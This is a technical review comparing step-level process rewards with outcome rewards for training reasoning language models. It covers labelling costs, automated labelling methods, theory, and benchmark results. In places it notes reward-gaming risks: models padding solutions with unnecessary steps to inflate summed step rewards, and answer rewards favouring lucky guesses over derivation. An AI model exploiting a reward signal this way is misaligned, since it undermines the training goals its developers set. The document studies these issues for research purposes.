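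*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* tested decisions governed by written policies, where a program can check whether each reason the model cites affected the decision. Rewards for the decision alone stopped being informative within a few steps. That happens when nearly every attempt gets the decision right, because the model learns as little from a group of identical successes as from a group of failures. But on a different set of tasks, training on exact rewards brought no significant gain, so the benefit depended on the setting.

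Evidence about learned step rewards is less encouraging. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), which compares process and outcome rewards in small language models, warns that step feedback can make training less stable and produce needlessly long reasoning. The exact checks in the logic and policy experiments avoid the errors of a learned PRM, but they require a known chain of correct reasoning, which most real problems lack.

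A high score on final answers can also include correct answers whose reasoning step feedback would have rejected. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) proposes that answer rewards teach models to guess a result and check it instead of deriving it, because a lucky guess earns the same reward as a derivation and giving up earns none. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing and checking could be rewarded there too. The explanation is still a conjecture, and the paper names a controlled training study as the next experiment to run.

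The PRM's advantage in OpenAI's 2023 result may have been an artefact of weak policies. Lightman and colleagues' policy wrote a solution and stopped, so a separate scorer had to find its mistakes. R1-Zero learned to look for its own mistakes, and training on 5.3 million graded solutions reinforced the habits that worked, which may have made outside step feedback redundant. The improvement on the hardest MATH problems fits this explanation, as does the fact that DeepSeek-AI and Moonshot AI both did without PRMs. R1-Zero's results contradict the hope that the advantage would carry over to training, but not the 2023 measurement itself, which was about choosing among finished answers. DeepSeek-AI agrees that PRMs do this well.

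The other reading is that developers invested too little in process methods. DeepSeek-AI spent 101,000 GPU-hours on its main run of answer training and summarises its early attempt at a PRM in one paragraph. Cui and colleagues blame the slow progress of dense rewards on the resources needed to keep a PRM up to date during training, and say that their own method removes that requirement. Agrawal and colleagues assume that process supervision is useful and ask only how to add it without losing the reliability of the answer check. An objection to this reading is that companies competing for small gains in accuracy would have strong reason to pursue process methods if these offered such gains, but the companies that describe their training have mostly used other methods.

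The matched tests favour the under-investment explanation, but only for step rewards used alongside answer checks. Whether the gain from combining them holds in a model the size of R1-Zero is still an open question, and cost alone does not explain why. At DeepSeek-AI's prices, a second run of the same length would have cost another $202,000, plus the cost of building and running the PRM.

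## What step labels cost in human work and compute

A PRM for a run like R1-Zero's would need step labels, which take human work or compute to produce. Most comparisons of PRMs and ORMs train both on the same number of solutions, so a PRM's lead may disappear if both instead get the same amount of human work and compute.

### Paying people to read solutions

OpenAI's labellers produced 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions. Lightman and colleagues discarded labels used only for quality control and labels from tasks a labeller couldn't finish. That left a training set of about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, roughly a quarter fewer labels than the labellers produced.

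About the first 5% of the labels came from a slower procedure. Labellers judged several possible next steps at each point in a solution, and could write their own if all of them were bad. Many of the alternatives repeated each other, and labellers spent much of their time on long, uninteresting solutions. The researchers then switched to showing labellers whole solutions, over ten rounds. Between rounds they retrained the PRM on all the labels so far and used it to choose which wrong solutions to label next.

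Finding good labellers also took work. Candidates answered 30 test questions, and OpenAI admitted only those who agreed with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. OpenAI mixed more test questions into the later work to identify labellers whose quality had slipped. The 75% threshold is weak evidence of the finished dataset's error rate because it was only the minimum for admission. Pisano and Navigli (2026) nevertheless argue in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* that it means up to a quarter of the labels could be wrong.

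Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind collected 9,856 step labels, which covered only 1,560 solutions. They tested 91 candidate annotators and accepted 21. They later dropped four who disagreed too often with the others, which removed 21% of the training data. After this filtering, two annotators picked the same first mistake 92% of the time.

Annotators agreed much less on whether the reasoning was sound in solutions with correct answers. They gave the same verdict 87% of the time, but two people who called nearly everything sound would also agree often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was 0.915 for finding the first mistake and 0.34 for judging solutions with correct answers. Annotators were therefore least consistent on solutions like the £84 one, which added trips to crates, and an answer key can't catch the mistakes in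 these solutions.

If a label takes half a minute and a labeller costs $30 an hour, which are both guesses, OpenAI's labels would have taken about 9,000 hours and cost about $270,000. That is more than the $202,000 of GPU time in DeepSeek-AI's main R1-Zero run.

Outcome labels take far less human work than step labels. OpenAI's outcome reward model learned from 100 random solutions per problem. If it used the same 12,000 problems, that comes to 1.2 million solutions, 16 times as many as the process reward model had. Uesato and colleagues estimate that a reference answer provides 1 to 4 tokens of supervision per question, compared with hundreds for a written solution. Someone still has to work out the answer to each new problem, but that answer can be used to check any number of solutions, while a step label applies to only one step of one solution.

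### Choosing which solutions to label

Labels are more useful on some solutions than on others. Lightman and colleagues tested this with active learning, in which a model chooses the examples to label. They trained a small PRM on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 more per problem. Of the solutions they then selected for labeling, 80% were the highest-scoring with wrong answers, and 20% were the highest-scoring of the rest. They estimated that getting the same performance from randomly chosen solutions would take about 2.6 times as many labels.

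The experiment used the large PRM as the labeller, so nobody has shown the same saving with people. Active learning also needs an answer key to find the wrong solutions, and many solutions to choose from. The gain seemed to weaken when 200 solutions were selected out of 1,000, probably because the selected solutions were less varied. Retraining the small PRM between rounds was unstable and gave no improvement, although OpenAI had used similar retraining to collect PRM800K.

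### Labels from sampled completions

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the human labeller with sampling. Their method labels a solution as follows:

1. Cut the solution off after a line.
2. Have a second model, the completer, finish it N times from that point.
3. Compare each final answer with the known one.
4. Label the line good if at least one answer is right (a hard label), or use the share of right answers as its score (a soft label).
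5. Repeat for every line.

In the £88 solution to the courier problem, the completer might reach the correct answer, £84, in 5 of 8 attempts from line 2 (48 bottles). Line 2 would then get a soft label of 0.625 and a hard label of "good". From line 3, which wrongly leaves 44 bottles, the completer might fail all 8 times, so both labels would mark the subtraction as bad.

Labeling each line of a ten-line solution with 8 sampled completions takes 80 completions. Each completion writes the lines still missing, so together they produce 8 × (9 + 8 + … + 0) = 360 lines, 36 times as much text as the solution itself. For K lines and N samples per line, the multiple is N(K − 1)/2, assuming the completed solutions are all about the same length. With 8 samples per line, it is 116 for a 30-line solution and 396 for a 100-line one, while checking only the final answer requires no extra text.

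Wang and colleagues labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems, using 8 completions for each line. If the solutions averaged six lines, that took about 21 million completions. They say the method needs a lot of compute but still costs much less than human labelling.

The researchers checked the labels against 160 GSM8K steps they annotated by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and 4 samples per step, the hard labels agreed with the human ones 86% of the time. More samples made the hard labels worse, because a step is marked correct if any completion from it reaches the right answer. If a wrong step leads to the right answer by luck in 5% of completions, it will be mislabeled 19% of the time with 4 samples and 34% of the time with 8. The training labels came from a 7-billion-parameter completer with 8 samples, so they were probably less than 86%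 accurate. Their accuracy on the harder MATH problems is unknown.

Hard problems cause the opposite error, where the method labels a correct line bad. If the completer can finish a sound solution only 10% of the time, all 8 attempts fail in 43% of cases. If it can finish only 1% of the time, all 8 fail in 92% of cases.

The PRM trained on these labels still chose correct answers more often than an ORM trained on the same solutions. The table shows each method's accuracy when choosing among 256 solutions.

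| Policy | GSM8K: vote | GSM8K: ORM | GSM8K: PRM | MATH500: vote | MATH500: ORM | MATH500: PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | 88.0% | 91.8% | 93.2% | 39.4% | 40.4% | 44.5% |
| LLemma-34B | 82.6% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 44.2% | 43.7% | 46.0% |
| DeepSeek-67B | 88.2% | 92.6% | 93.3% | 45.4% | 45.3% | 47.0% |

The PRM scored 0.7 to 1.4 points higher than the ORM on GSM8K and 1.7 to 4.1 points higher on MATH500. Wang and colleagues suggest that the gap is smaller on GSM8K because its solutions are shorter, which makes them easier for an ORM to score.

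They also used the scorers to train two 7-billion-parameter policies. With one greedy attempt per problem, Mistral-7B's accuracy on MATH rose from 28.6% to 31.3% with ORM rewards and to 33.0% with step rewards. Across both policies and both benchmarks, accuracy was 0.8 to 2.4 points higher with step rewards than with ORM rewards. This is a rare case of step rewards alone beating outcome rewards in training, but the outcome rewards came from a learned ORM, whereas DeepSeek-AI used a program that checks answers.

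All these comparisons train the PRM and the ORM on equal numbers of solutions. With only 10,000 training examples, the PRM was about 4 points ahead. But if those solutions were ten lines long, labeling them would take as much generated text as producing 360,000 more solutions with checked answers. A fair comparison would use an ORM trained on that many solutions, which the paper doesn't include.

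On MATH, the automatic labels also produced a better scorer than PRM800K. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the size of their dataset, which was four times as large, and to PRM800K's solutions coming from GPT-4, which writes differently from the open models they were scoring. Human labels therefore become less useful when a developer moves to a different policy, and new ones cost as much as the first set.

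### Cheaper ways to find the first error

Math-Shepherd samples completions from every line of a solution. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) points out that, for wrong solutions, this wastes most of the compute, because a PRM needs only the position of the first mistake. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) introduced OmegaPRM, which finds that position by binary search. It samples completions from the middle of the solution. If any reach the right answer, the first mistake must come later, and if none do, it must come earlier. The search then repeats on the half that contains the mistake. In the paper's example, three rounds find an error at the seventh step.

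For a 20-line solution with 8 samples per round, the search produces on average about 18 times as much text as the solution, compared with 76 times for sampling from every line. Finding an error at line 18 takes about 8 times as much text as the solution, because most completions start near the end, while finding one at line 2 takes about 25 times as much.

The search finds the first mistake only if every round is right. If each round is right 90% of the time, all five rounds are right only 59% of the time. The search also assumes that no completion recovers after the first mistake, which is often false for reasoning models that correct themselves.

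OmegaPRM also reuses the completions, which simpler methods throw away, by adding them to a tree of partial solutions. Each completion helps label an earlier line and becomes a new solution to search. *MM-PRM* (2025), which builds step scorers for mathematics problems with images, describes tree search as the most effective of the automatic methods.

A language model can also judge the steps. In *Dynamic and Generalizable Process Reward Modeling*, Yin, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a model compare good and bad outputs, write down why the good ones were better, and organise the reasons into a tree of criteria for scoring later steps. Building the tree took about 7,000 input tokens and 3,000 output tokens per sample. That comes to about 5 cents, assuming $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Paying a person to label one PRM800K solution would cost roughly $2.70 at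 the prices guessed above. Yin and colleagues also report that their method costs much less than manual labelling.

A good judge takes far more compute per step than a small PRM. On PRMBench, which tests how well models find errors in reasoning steps, the full DeepSeek-R1 scored 69.5 as a judge and 76.5 with the criteria tree. Small PRMs scored 52.0 when trained on PRM800K and 47.0 when trained on Math-Shepherd's labels. R1 has 671 billion parameters, compared with about 7 billion for the PRMs.

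Exact step labels can take little human work or compute when a program can work out the best move. Pisano and Navigli generated 984,974 step labels from 14,714 planning puzzles, such as the Tower of Hanoi. A planning program found the best solution from each position, and fixed rules graded every candidate move from 0 (illegal) to 1 (part of a best solution). This ran on ordinary processors, without sampling from a language model. Adding these labels to PRM800K and Math-Shepherd's data improved the resulting PRMs, even on mathematics, but the method can't label mathematics solutions directly.

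Scorers that learn step rewards from final answers, such as PRIME, need no step labels, but they add a second model to training, which takes more compute. Yin and colleagues found that a similar token-level scorer needed a lot of data to work well.

### Keeping the scorer up to date

A scorer can become less useful as the policy it helped to train improves. Before reinforcement learning, using Math-Shepherd's PRM to choose among Mistral-7B's solutions gave 37.3% accuracy on MATH500, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. After training, the PRM gave 41.1% and the vote 42.3%, though the PRM was still a point ahead on GSM8K. Wang and colleagues think the original scorer was too weak to judge the improved policy. In another test, choosing a large policy's solutions with a much smaller scorer did worse than voting. A stronger policy may therefore need a larger scorer as well as new labels.

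Retraining the scorer isn't always necessary. Uesato and colleagues retrained their ORM after every round for policies that started from a prompt. For policies that started by imitating human solutions, they kept the scorer fixed because retraining had made no significant difference in early tests. Those runs had only five rounds, on grade-school problems.

New labels take much more compute when the reasoning is long, which partly supports DeepSeek-AI's complaint about the resources needed for retraining. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million solutions during training. Suppose each had 100 steps, and a developer labelled 1% of the solutions by sampling 8 completions per step. The completions would contain about four times as much text as the entire training run. Using binary search to find the first wrong step would cut this to about a quarter of the run's text, if the labels were still reliable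 for solutions in which the model revises its earlier steps.

### How much data each kind of supervision needs

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, mathematically compared how many solutions a learner needs when it sees only a total reward for each one and when it sees the reward for every step. Their method estimates the step rewards whose sums best fit the observed totals, then treats those estimates as if they were step labels.

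This can work because a bad line recurs in many solutions that fail, which is also why averaging over samples works. Errors in the estimated rewards for an opening and an ending could in principle cancel out, but they can't cancel every time if many openings lead to the same situation and the ending doesn't depend on which opening came before. In that case, a good fit to the totals limits both errors.

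Let H be the number of steps, n the number of solutions, |R| the number of candidate reward functions and δ the allowed chance of failure. Ignoring constants, the error in estimating how well a policy performs is at most

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n).

C is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes a step in a given situation and how often the data contain that step, so it measures how well the data cover what the new policy does. Outcome supervision needs at most about H³ × C × log(|R|/δ) / ε² solutions to get the error down to ε. Even with step labels, a learner needs at least about C/ε² solutions in the worst case.

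Earlier analyses of outcome data used the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old policy's for whole solutions, which can be far larger than the ratio for single steps. If the new policy is 1.5 times as likely to take each of 20 good steps, it is about 3,300 times as likely to write the whole solution. Jia and colleagues proved that the ratio for single steps is enough. They conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than step supervision, up to powers of the number of steps H, and that any gap in experiments probably comes from the algorithms.

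The theorem is weaker evidence about cost than this conclusion suggests. For 20 steps, H³ is 8,000, so the bound allows outcome supervision to need thousands of times as many solutions as step supervision. The real gap may be much smaller, but the bound is too loose to show whether labelling only answers is cheaper when a step-labelled solution costs 20 or 70 times as much.

The assumptions also fit language models poorly. Jia and colleagues assume that all the data come from one policy before learning starts, and leave data gathered during training to future work. Their assumptions also require different openings to lead to the same situation. When a language model writes token by token, the situation is the entire text so far, so different openings can never lead to the same one. Jia and colleagues note that the single-step ratio then becomes essentially the whole-solution ratio, so both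 kinds of supervision require an enormous amount of data.

The theorem also assumes that the total equals the sum of the true step rewards. That assumption fails when an answer check gives the £84 solution full marks despite its bad first line. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether answer labels can teach a model to avoid lucky reasoning.

Jia and colleagues also warn against using the chance of success as a step reward, as Math-Shepherd's soft labels would. When such rewards are summed, a model can raise its total by padding a solution with unnecessary steps, as it can with other PRM scores. They construct a case in which training on such rewards loses at least a third of the maximum total reward. They prove that rewarding the change in the chance of success avoids the problem. Padding then earns nothing, and the rewards in a solution add up to its final result minus the initial chance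 of success.

Measuring the change between neighbouring lines takes far more sampling. With 8 completions per line and a chance of success near one half, the standard error of the difference is about 0.25, which is larger than most real changes. Reducing it to 0.05 takes about 200 completions per line.

### When step labels pay

Suppose one step-labelled solution takes the same resources to produce as q answer-checked solutions, and a learner learns as much from it as from m answer-checked solutions. Step labels are worth collecting when m is greater than q.

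The amount of information in each kind of label gives a rough value for m. This estimate assumes a 20-line solution in which the first mistake is equally likely to be on any line. If the policy solves half its problems, an answer check provides 1 bit on average, and adding the location of the first mistake raises this to 3.2 bits, so m is about 3. At a 5% success rate m is about 15, and at 1% it is about 54. The table compares these values of m with the price of each labelling method for the same 20-line solution.

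| Labelling method | Price q | Pays when the policy's success rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge writing 3,000 tokens on a 500-token solution | at least 7 | 15% |
| Sampling, searching by halves | 19 | 4% |
| Person, at the guessed $2.70 and 4 cents per generated solution | 68 | 0.8% |
| Sampling from every line | 77 | 0.7% |

These thresholds are only a guide, because bits don't translate directly into accuracy. The 4 cents is also what DeepSeek-AI's far longer solutions cost, so human labels on short solutions would look worse. If active learning made human labels 2.6 times as useful, the human threshold would rise to about 2.5%. In OpenAI's test, the only large one with human labels, the ORM had about 16 times as many solutions as the PRM and still did worse. That suggests m was above 16 for PRM800K's carefully chosen solutions, but it doesn't show that m reached 68.

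The calculation also makes sampling look better than it is on the hardest problems. When the policy succeeds 4% of the time, all 8 completions from a correct opening line fail 72% of the time, so the labels are often wrong at the success rates where they would start to be worth the compute. A judge or a person can label a step even if the policy can't finish the problem.

Late mistakes in long solutions also raise m, because an answer check penalizes all the correct lines before them. They lower q too when the labels come from binary search, which finds late errors with less work than early ones.

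Without reference answers, a program can't label solutions by checking their final answers. A person judging a proof has to look for its first mistake anyway, so q falls to about 1 and step labels are worth collecting whenever the model learns anything extra from them. The step labels have to come from people, a language-model judge or a formal checker, because sampling also needs a known answer to compare with.

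## Whether the advantage shrinks as models get stronger

By the rough estimate above, step labels are worth collecting mainly when the policy fails most of its problems. Stronger models fail less often, so the advantage OpenAI measured in 2023 could shrink. It could also shrink because a strong model already catches the mistakes a scorer would catch, because the scorer is weaker than the model it judges, or because labels made for short, clean solutions don't fit long reasoning that corrects itself. A harder test would restore the advantage if it shrank because the test was too easy, but not if the model finds all its own mistakes.

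### How much a perfect scorer could add

If a policy solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of N attempts is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^N. A perfect scorer would always pick a correct attempt when there is one. With 64 attempts, it would add 5 percentage points on a problem with p = 95%, 91 points at p = 5% and 6 points at p = 0.1%. The gain comes mainly from problems that the policy can solve but usually doesn't. Majority voting already captures some of this gain, so a scorer can beat it only when the right answer appears but another answer gets more votes.

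On the 2024 AIME, a scorer choosing among DeepSeek-R1's answers could barely improve on majority voting. *DeepSeek-R1* reports 79.8% accuracy with one attempt and 86.7% by majority vote over 64 attempts. At least one of the 64 attempts was correct on 90.0% of the problems. The exam has 30 problems, so the vote solved 26, and a scorer that picked a correct attempt whenever there was one would have solved 27. That is a gain of at most 3.3 points, compared with the 8.6 points by which OpenAI's PRM beat majority voting on MATH.

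The same paper gives results for weaker models, including several small ones that DeepSeek-AI trained to imitate R1. Among these weaker models, the gain from voting rises and then falls as the models get stronger.

| Model | One attempt | Vote over 64 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | 4.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0% | 26.7% | 10.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9% | 52.7% | 23.8 |
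| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 50.4% | 80.0% | 29.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5% | 83.3% | 27.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7% | 80.0% | 10.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70.0% | 86.7% | 16.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6% | 83.3% | 10.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 86.7% | 6.9 |

The last six models score between 50% and 80% with one attempt, but with voting they all solve 24 to 26 of the 30 problems. Scores this close to the maximum can't show whether one way of choosing answers is a few points better than another.

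*Is PRM Necessary?* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a real step scorer on two strong reasoning models, R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Each model wrote up to 64 solutions per problem, and Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter scorer, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, chose the solution whose worst step scored highest. The table compares the results at 64 attempts with the earlier test by Zhang and colleagues, in which a small PRM chose among 128 solutions from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. CNMO is a Chinese high-school olympiad.

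| Policy | Test | Majority vote | PRM chooses | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH500 | 44.8% | 54.6% | 90.2% |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | 76.7% | 76.7% | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME 2025 | 76.7% | 76.7% | 93.3% |
| QwQ-32B | CNMO 2024 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | CNMO 2024 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2024 | 86.7% | 86.7% | 93.3% |
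| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME 2024 | 86.7% | 86.7% | 93.3% |

The PRM tied with the vote in all six tests on the reasoning models. Across all 24 comparisons, including the runs with 8, 16 and 32 attempts, it won 2, lost 5 and tied 17. Feng and colleagues write in their abstract that current PRMs underperform voting, which slightly overstates these results.

A perfect scorer would have solved five more AIME 2025 problems than the vote, so the ceiling can't explain the ties there. Correct answers weren't especially rare either. On four of the five problems, 22, 14, 6 and 1 of R1's 64 attempts were correct. On the fifth, 34 were correct, so a majority vote should have solved it, and one of the paper's figures is probably wrong. The scorer had correct solutions to choose from but didn't pick enough of them to beat the vote.

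Even a perfect step scorer might not reach the ceiling, because it would reject a correct answer that was only a lucky guess.

### What the model's own checking leaves behind

R1 and QwQ-32B write long reasoning in which they check their results and start again when they find an error. Suppose such a model goes wrong on 40 of 100 attempts and repairs 30 of them, leaving 10 with mistakes its own checks missed. A scorer that would have caught 30 of the original 40 might catch none of those 10 if it relies on the same signs of error as the model's checks.

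Step-error benchmarks measure how well a model spots mistakes in a solution. The most widely used is *PROCESSBENCH*, which requires the model to identify the earliest wrong step or declare every step correct. A wrong step can be a miscalculation, an invalid deduction, a misunderstood concept or a missing condition. According to the 2025 survey *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents*, the benchmark has 3,400 solutions, mostly to competition and olympiad problems, with human labels for where the error occurs. *Sailing by the Stars* lists several other benchmarks, including PRMBench, which sorts errors into detailed types.

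The *PROCESSBENCH* score is the harmonic mean of a judge's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on flawless ones, so it penalises a judge that approves everything. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, for example, approved all the flawless solutions to GSM8K problems but located only 15.5% of the errors in flawed ones, which gives a score of 26.8.

Feng and colleagues used it to compare trained step scorers, which output only a number for each step, with reasoning models prompted to act as judges.

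| Judge | Type | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Trained scorer | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Trained scorer | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Trained scorer | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasons first | 60.8 | 63.5 | 47.9 | 39.8 | 53.0 |
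| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Reasons first | 84.7 | 79.5 | 73.4 | 69.3 | 76.7 |
| QwQ-32B | Reasons first | 90.2 | 86.5 | 81.2 | 77.0 | 83.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasons first | 89.3 | 86.5 | 82.1 | 76.0 | 83.5 |

R1 and QwQ-32B beat every trained scorer in the comparison, although their developers used no step labels in reinforcement learning. Feng and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on checked answers alone, and its *PROCESSBENCH* score rose with its accuracy during training. On GSM8K and MATH, its ability to judge solutions improved sharply within the first 80 training steps, before its ability to solve problems did. Answer rewards evidently teach some of the skill that OpenAI paid labellers to put into a separate model.

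If a strong policy is the best available judge, it can rank its own solutions. With 64 attempts, R1 and QwQ-32B got four more problems right in total across the same six tests by ranking their own solutions than by taking the vote, and self-ranking did no worse on any test. The gain is small, and half of it came from R1 on AIME 2025.

Self-ranking is weakest on the problems where a scorer would be most useful. Feng and colleagues counted how many of the 64 solutions per problem each model approved on the hard problems that voting tended to miss. On those with at least one correct attempt, approved solutions were only slightly more likely to be correct than solutions picked at random. R1 approved 147 solutions, of which 37 (25%) were correct, compared with 21% of all its attempts. QwQ-32B approved 124, of which 6 (5%) were correct, compared with 4% of all its attempts.

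On one olympiad problem, 30% of R1's attempts were correct, but only 26% of the solutions it approved were, so filtering by its own judgement made the results slightly worse. Feng and colleagues still take the problem as a sign that the stronger solver evaluates itself more reliably, because only 4% of the solutions QwQ-32B approved were correct. A model seems to miss the same mistakes when judging a solution as when writing it.

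### Scorers weaker than the policy

A separate scorer could in principle catch errors the policy misses, but it is hard to find one good enough. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scores 78.3 on *PROCESSBENCH*, while the two policies it judged score more than 83. In the Math-Shepherd experiments, too, a small scorer did worse than voting when it judged a much larger policy.

Judging a solution seems to depend heavily on being able to solve the problem. Feng and colleagues checked which *PROCESSBENCH* problems each model could solve, then looked at its verdicts on other solutions to the same problems. Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, was right 73% of the time on problems it could solve and 31% on those it couldn't. For R1 the figures were 82% and 69%. Difficulty probably accounts for part of these gaps, because solutions to harder problems are also harder to check. Still, a policy that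 becomes stronger than its scorer will produce many solutions to problems the scorer can't solve.

They then gave each judge its own solution to consult. This raised the *PROCESSBENCH* score of the 32-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model from 45.1 to 63.9, although it started at 49.3 in another run in the same paper. R1's score fell from 83.5 to 81.1. Solving the problem first helps a weak judge, but a reasoning model probably already does something similar.

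Several groups have therefore built scorers that reason before they judge. *VRPRM* (2025), which applies the idea to problems with images, starts from the question of how a scorer that does not reason can reliably guide a policy that does. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) calls such scorers generative and describes them as easier to interpret than scorers that only output a number, but too dependent on the reasoning ability of the underlying model. The comparison above shows this dependence. At 7 billion parameters, the trained scorer reached 73.5 and the model that reasoned first reached only 53.0, but the reasoning model QwQ-32B beat a trained scorer more than twice its size.

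Zhang and colleagues object that scorers of this kind take a lot of compute to run. If R1 judged 64 of its own solutions and wrote as much for each verdict as for each solution, judging them would double the compute. A fair baseline would use that extra compute for 64 more attempts, although more attempts rarely improve voting once its accuracy has levelled off.

The opposite arrangement, with a scorer much larger than the policy, still gives clear gains. In *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on checked answers plus scores from a 7-billion-parameter PRM. The policy solved 74.9% of MATH500 in one attempt, compared with 69.7% for one trained on answers alone with twice as many attempts per training problem. On AMC 2023 the figures were 59.0% and 52.0%.

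Their PRM could still give a wrong solution a high score. One problem asked for the largest value of (wx + xy + yz) / (w² + x² + y² + z²) for positive numbers, which is about 0.81. The policy assumed that all four numbers were equal, reasoned coherently from there and got 0.75. The PRM gave this solution 0.736, while the wrong solutions in its group averaged 0.643. To keep such scores from competing with the answer check, Rezaei Ravari and colleagues subtract the group's average for wrong solutions, which leaves this one a bonus of 0.093.

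Size alone doesn't decide whether a scorer helps. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, the small PRM, with 3 billion parameters, scored an 8-billion-parameter policy and beat the vote by 9.8 points. That policy wrote short solutions with little self-correction, so its mistakes were presumably easier to find.

### Reasoning that corrects itself

PRM800K's labels stop at the first wrong step, but a model like R1 may correct a mistake later in the long reasoning trace it writes before its final response. Suppose a policy makes the subtraction slip in the courier problem and then notices it. Three ways of labelling that trace give different results.

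| Line | Stop at first error | Sample completions | Follow the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 = 4 crates | Good | Good | Good |
| 4 × 12 = 48 bottles | Good | Good | Good |
| 48 − 6 = 44 bottles | Bad | Probably good | Bad |
| 44 × £2 = £88 | No label | Probably good | Bad |
| Wait, 48 − 6 is 42 | No label | Good | Good |
| 42 × £2 = £84 | No label | Good | Good |

If labelling stops at the first error, the scorer has no examples of recovery to learn from. Math-Shepherd, which labels steps by sampling completions, tends to mark the mistake itself as good, because a policy that corrects itself will often still reach £84. The last column follows two rules from *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025). A step that builds on an earlier mistake is wrong (error propagation), and a step that corrects the mistake or starts on a sound new approach is right (error cessation).

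Yang and colleagues first tested existing scorers on solutions with correct final answers, comparing those with no wrong steps to those that contained a mistake and then corrected it. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B rated 98% of the first group as correct and 88% of the second. The figures were 93% and 59% for Skywork-PRM-7B, another open scorer, and 79% and 27% for Math-Shepherd's scorer. Using these scorers to choose among R1's solutions would penalise self-correction, which made R1 strong.

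The new rules need a judge that can follow a long argument. Yang and colleagues had people check the labels from three language models and found that OpenAI's o1 was right 96.3% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 72.6% and GPT-4o 66.8%. Sampling completions did badly because the labels depended on which model did the sampling. When two models of similar size labelled the same solutions this way, they agreed on only 79% of the steps, and agreement fell as solutions got longer.

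A 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on 1.7 million labels from the language-model judge reached 81.6% on MATH500 when choosing among 64 solutions from a policy of the same size. The best of five other scorers reached 77.8%. The labelling rules explain only part of this lead. In a separate test on identical solutions, training on labels up to the first error gave 78.0% and training on all the labels gave 79.2%, a difference of six problems. Adding solutions to the first-error set until both sets had the same number of labels closed the gap. Increasing the labels from 1 million to 1.7 million raised accuracy by 3 points. First-error labels therefore leave much of a long trace unused, but on MATH500 a developer can make up for that with more traces.

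Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonFlux-PRM*, approached the mismatch through data selection. They used scorers to pick 1,000 training examples from 59,000 long traces and fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on each selection. The model scored 68.4% on MATH500 after training on a random selection and 67.8% with examples picked by Math-Shepherd's scorer. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B as the scorer, it reached 77.0% when the examples were picked by their reasoning traces and 77.8% when they were picked only by the final responses that follow the traces. It reached 78.8% with 1,000 examples chosen by people.

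Zou and colleagues then trained their own 7-billion-parameter scorer on traces. Each step's target score combines its similarity to the final response, how well it fits the previous step, and GPT-4o's judgment of its logic. The whole trace also gets a score, based on how often another model solves the problem by following the overall strategy extracted from the trace. Data chosen with this scorer gave 84.8%. The design is imperfect because a step can resemble the final response without being correct, and GPT-4o was the least accurate of the three judges that Yang and colleagues tested on long reasoning. The result suggests that even imperfect labels help if they come from the right kind of text.

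### Harder problems and stronger policies

OpenAI's results suggest that the advantage does not shrink, because the PRM's lead grew with the number of attempts and its margin over majority voting was widest on the hardest exam. Models now solve those questions far more reliably, but harder ones have replaced them. R1 scored 61.8% on the wider set of 366 contest problems from 2024, which leaves far more room for improvement than its AIME score, especially in geometry and combinatorics, its weakest areas.

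Yang and colleagues report that their scorer's advantage over the average of the other five rose with difficulty, from 0.4 points on GSM8K to 6.0 on MATH500, 7.1 on OlympiadBench and 8.0 on the 2024 AIME. Solutions grew from about 2,300 to 12,900 tokens over the same range. The trend is weaker against the best of the five on each test, where the lead was −0.4, 3.8, 5.2 and 0 points. On the AIME, Math-Shepherd's scorer tied theirs at 8 problems out of 30. The comparison covers only PRMs, so it shows that fitting the scorer to the reasoning matters more on hard problems, but not how far any of them would beat an ORM or a vote.

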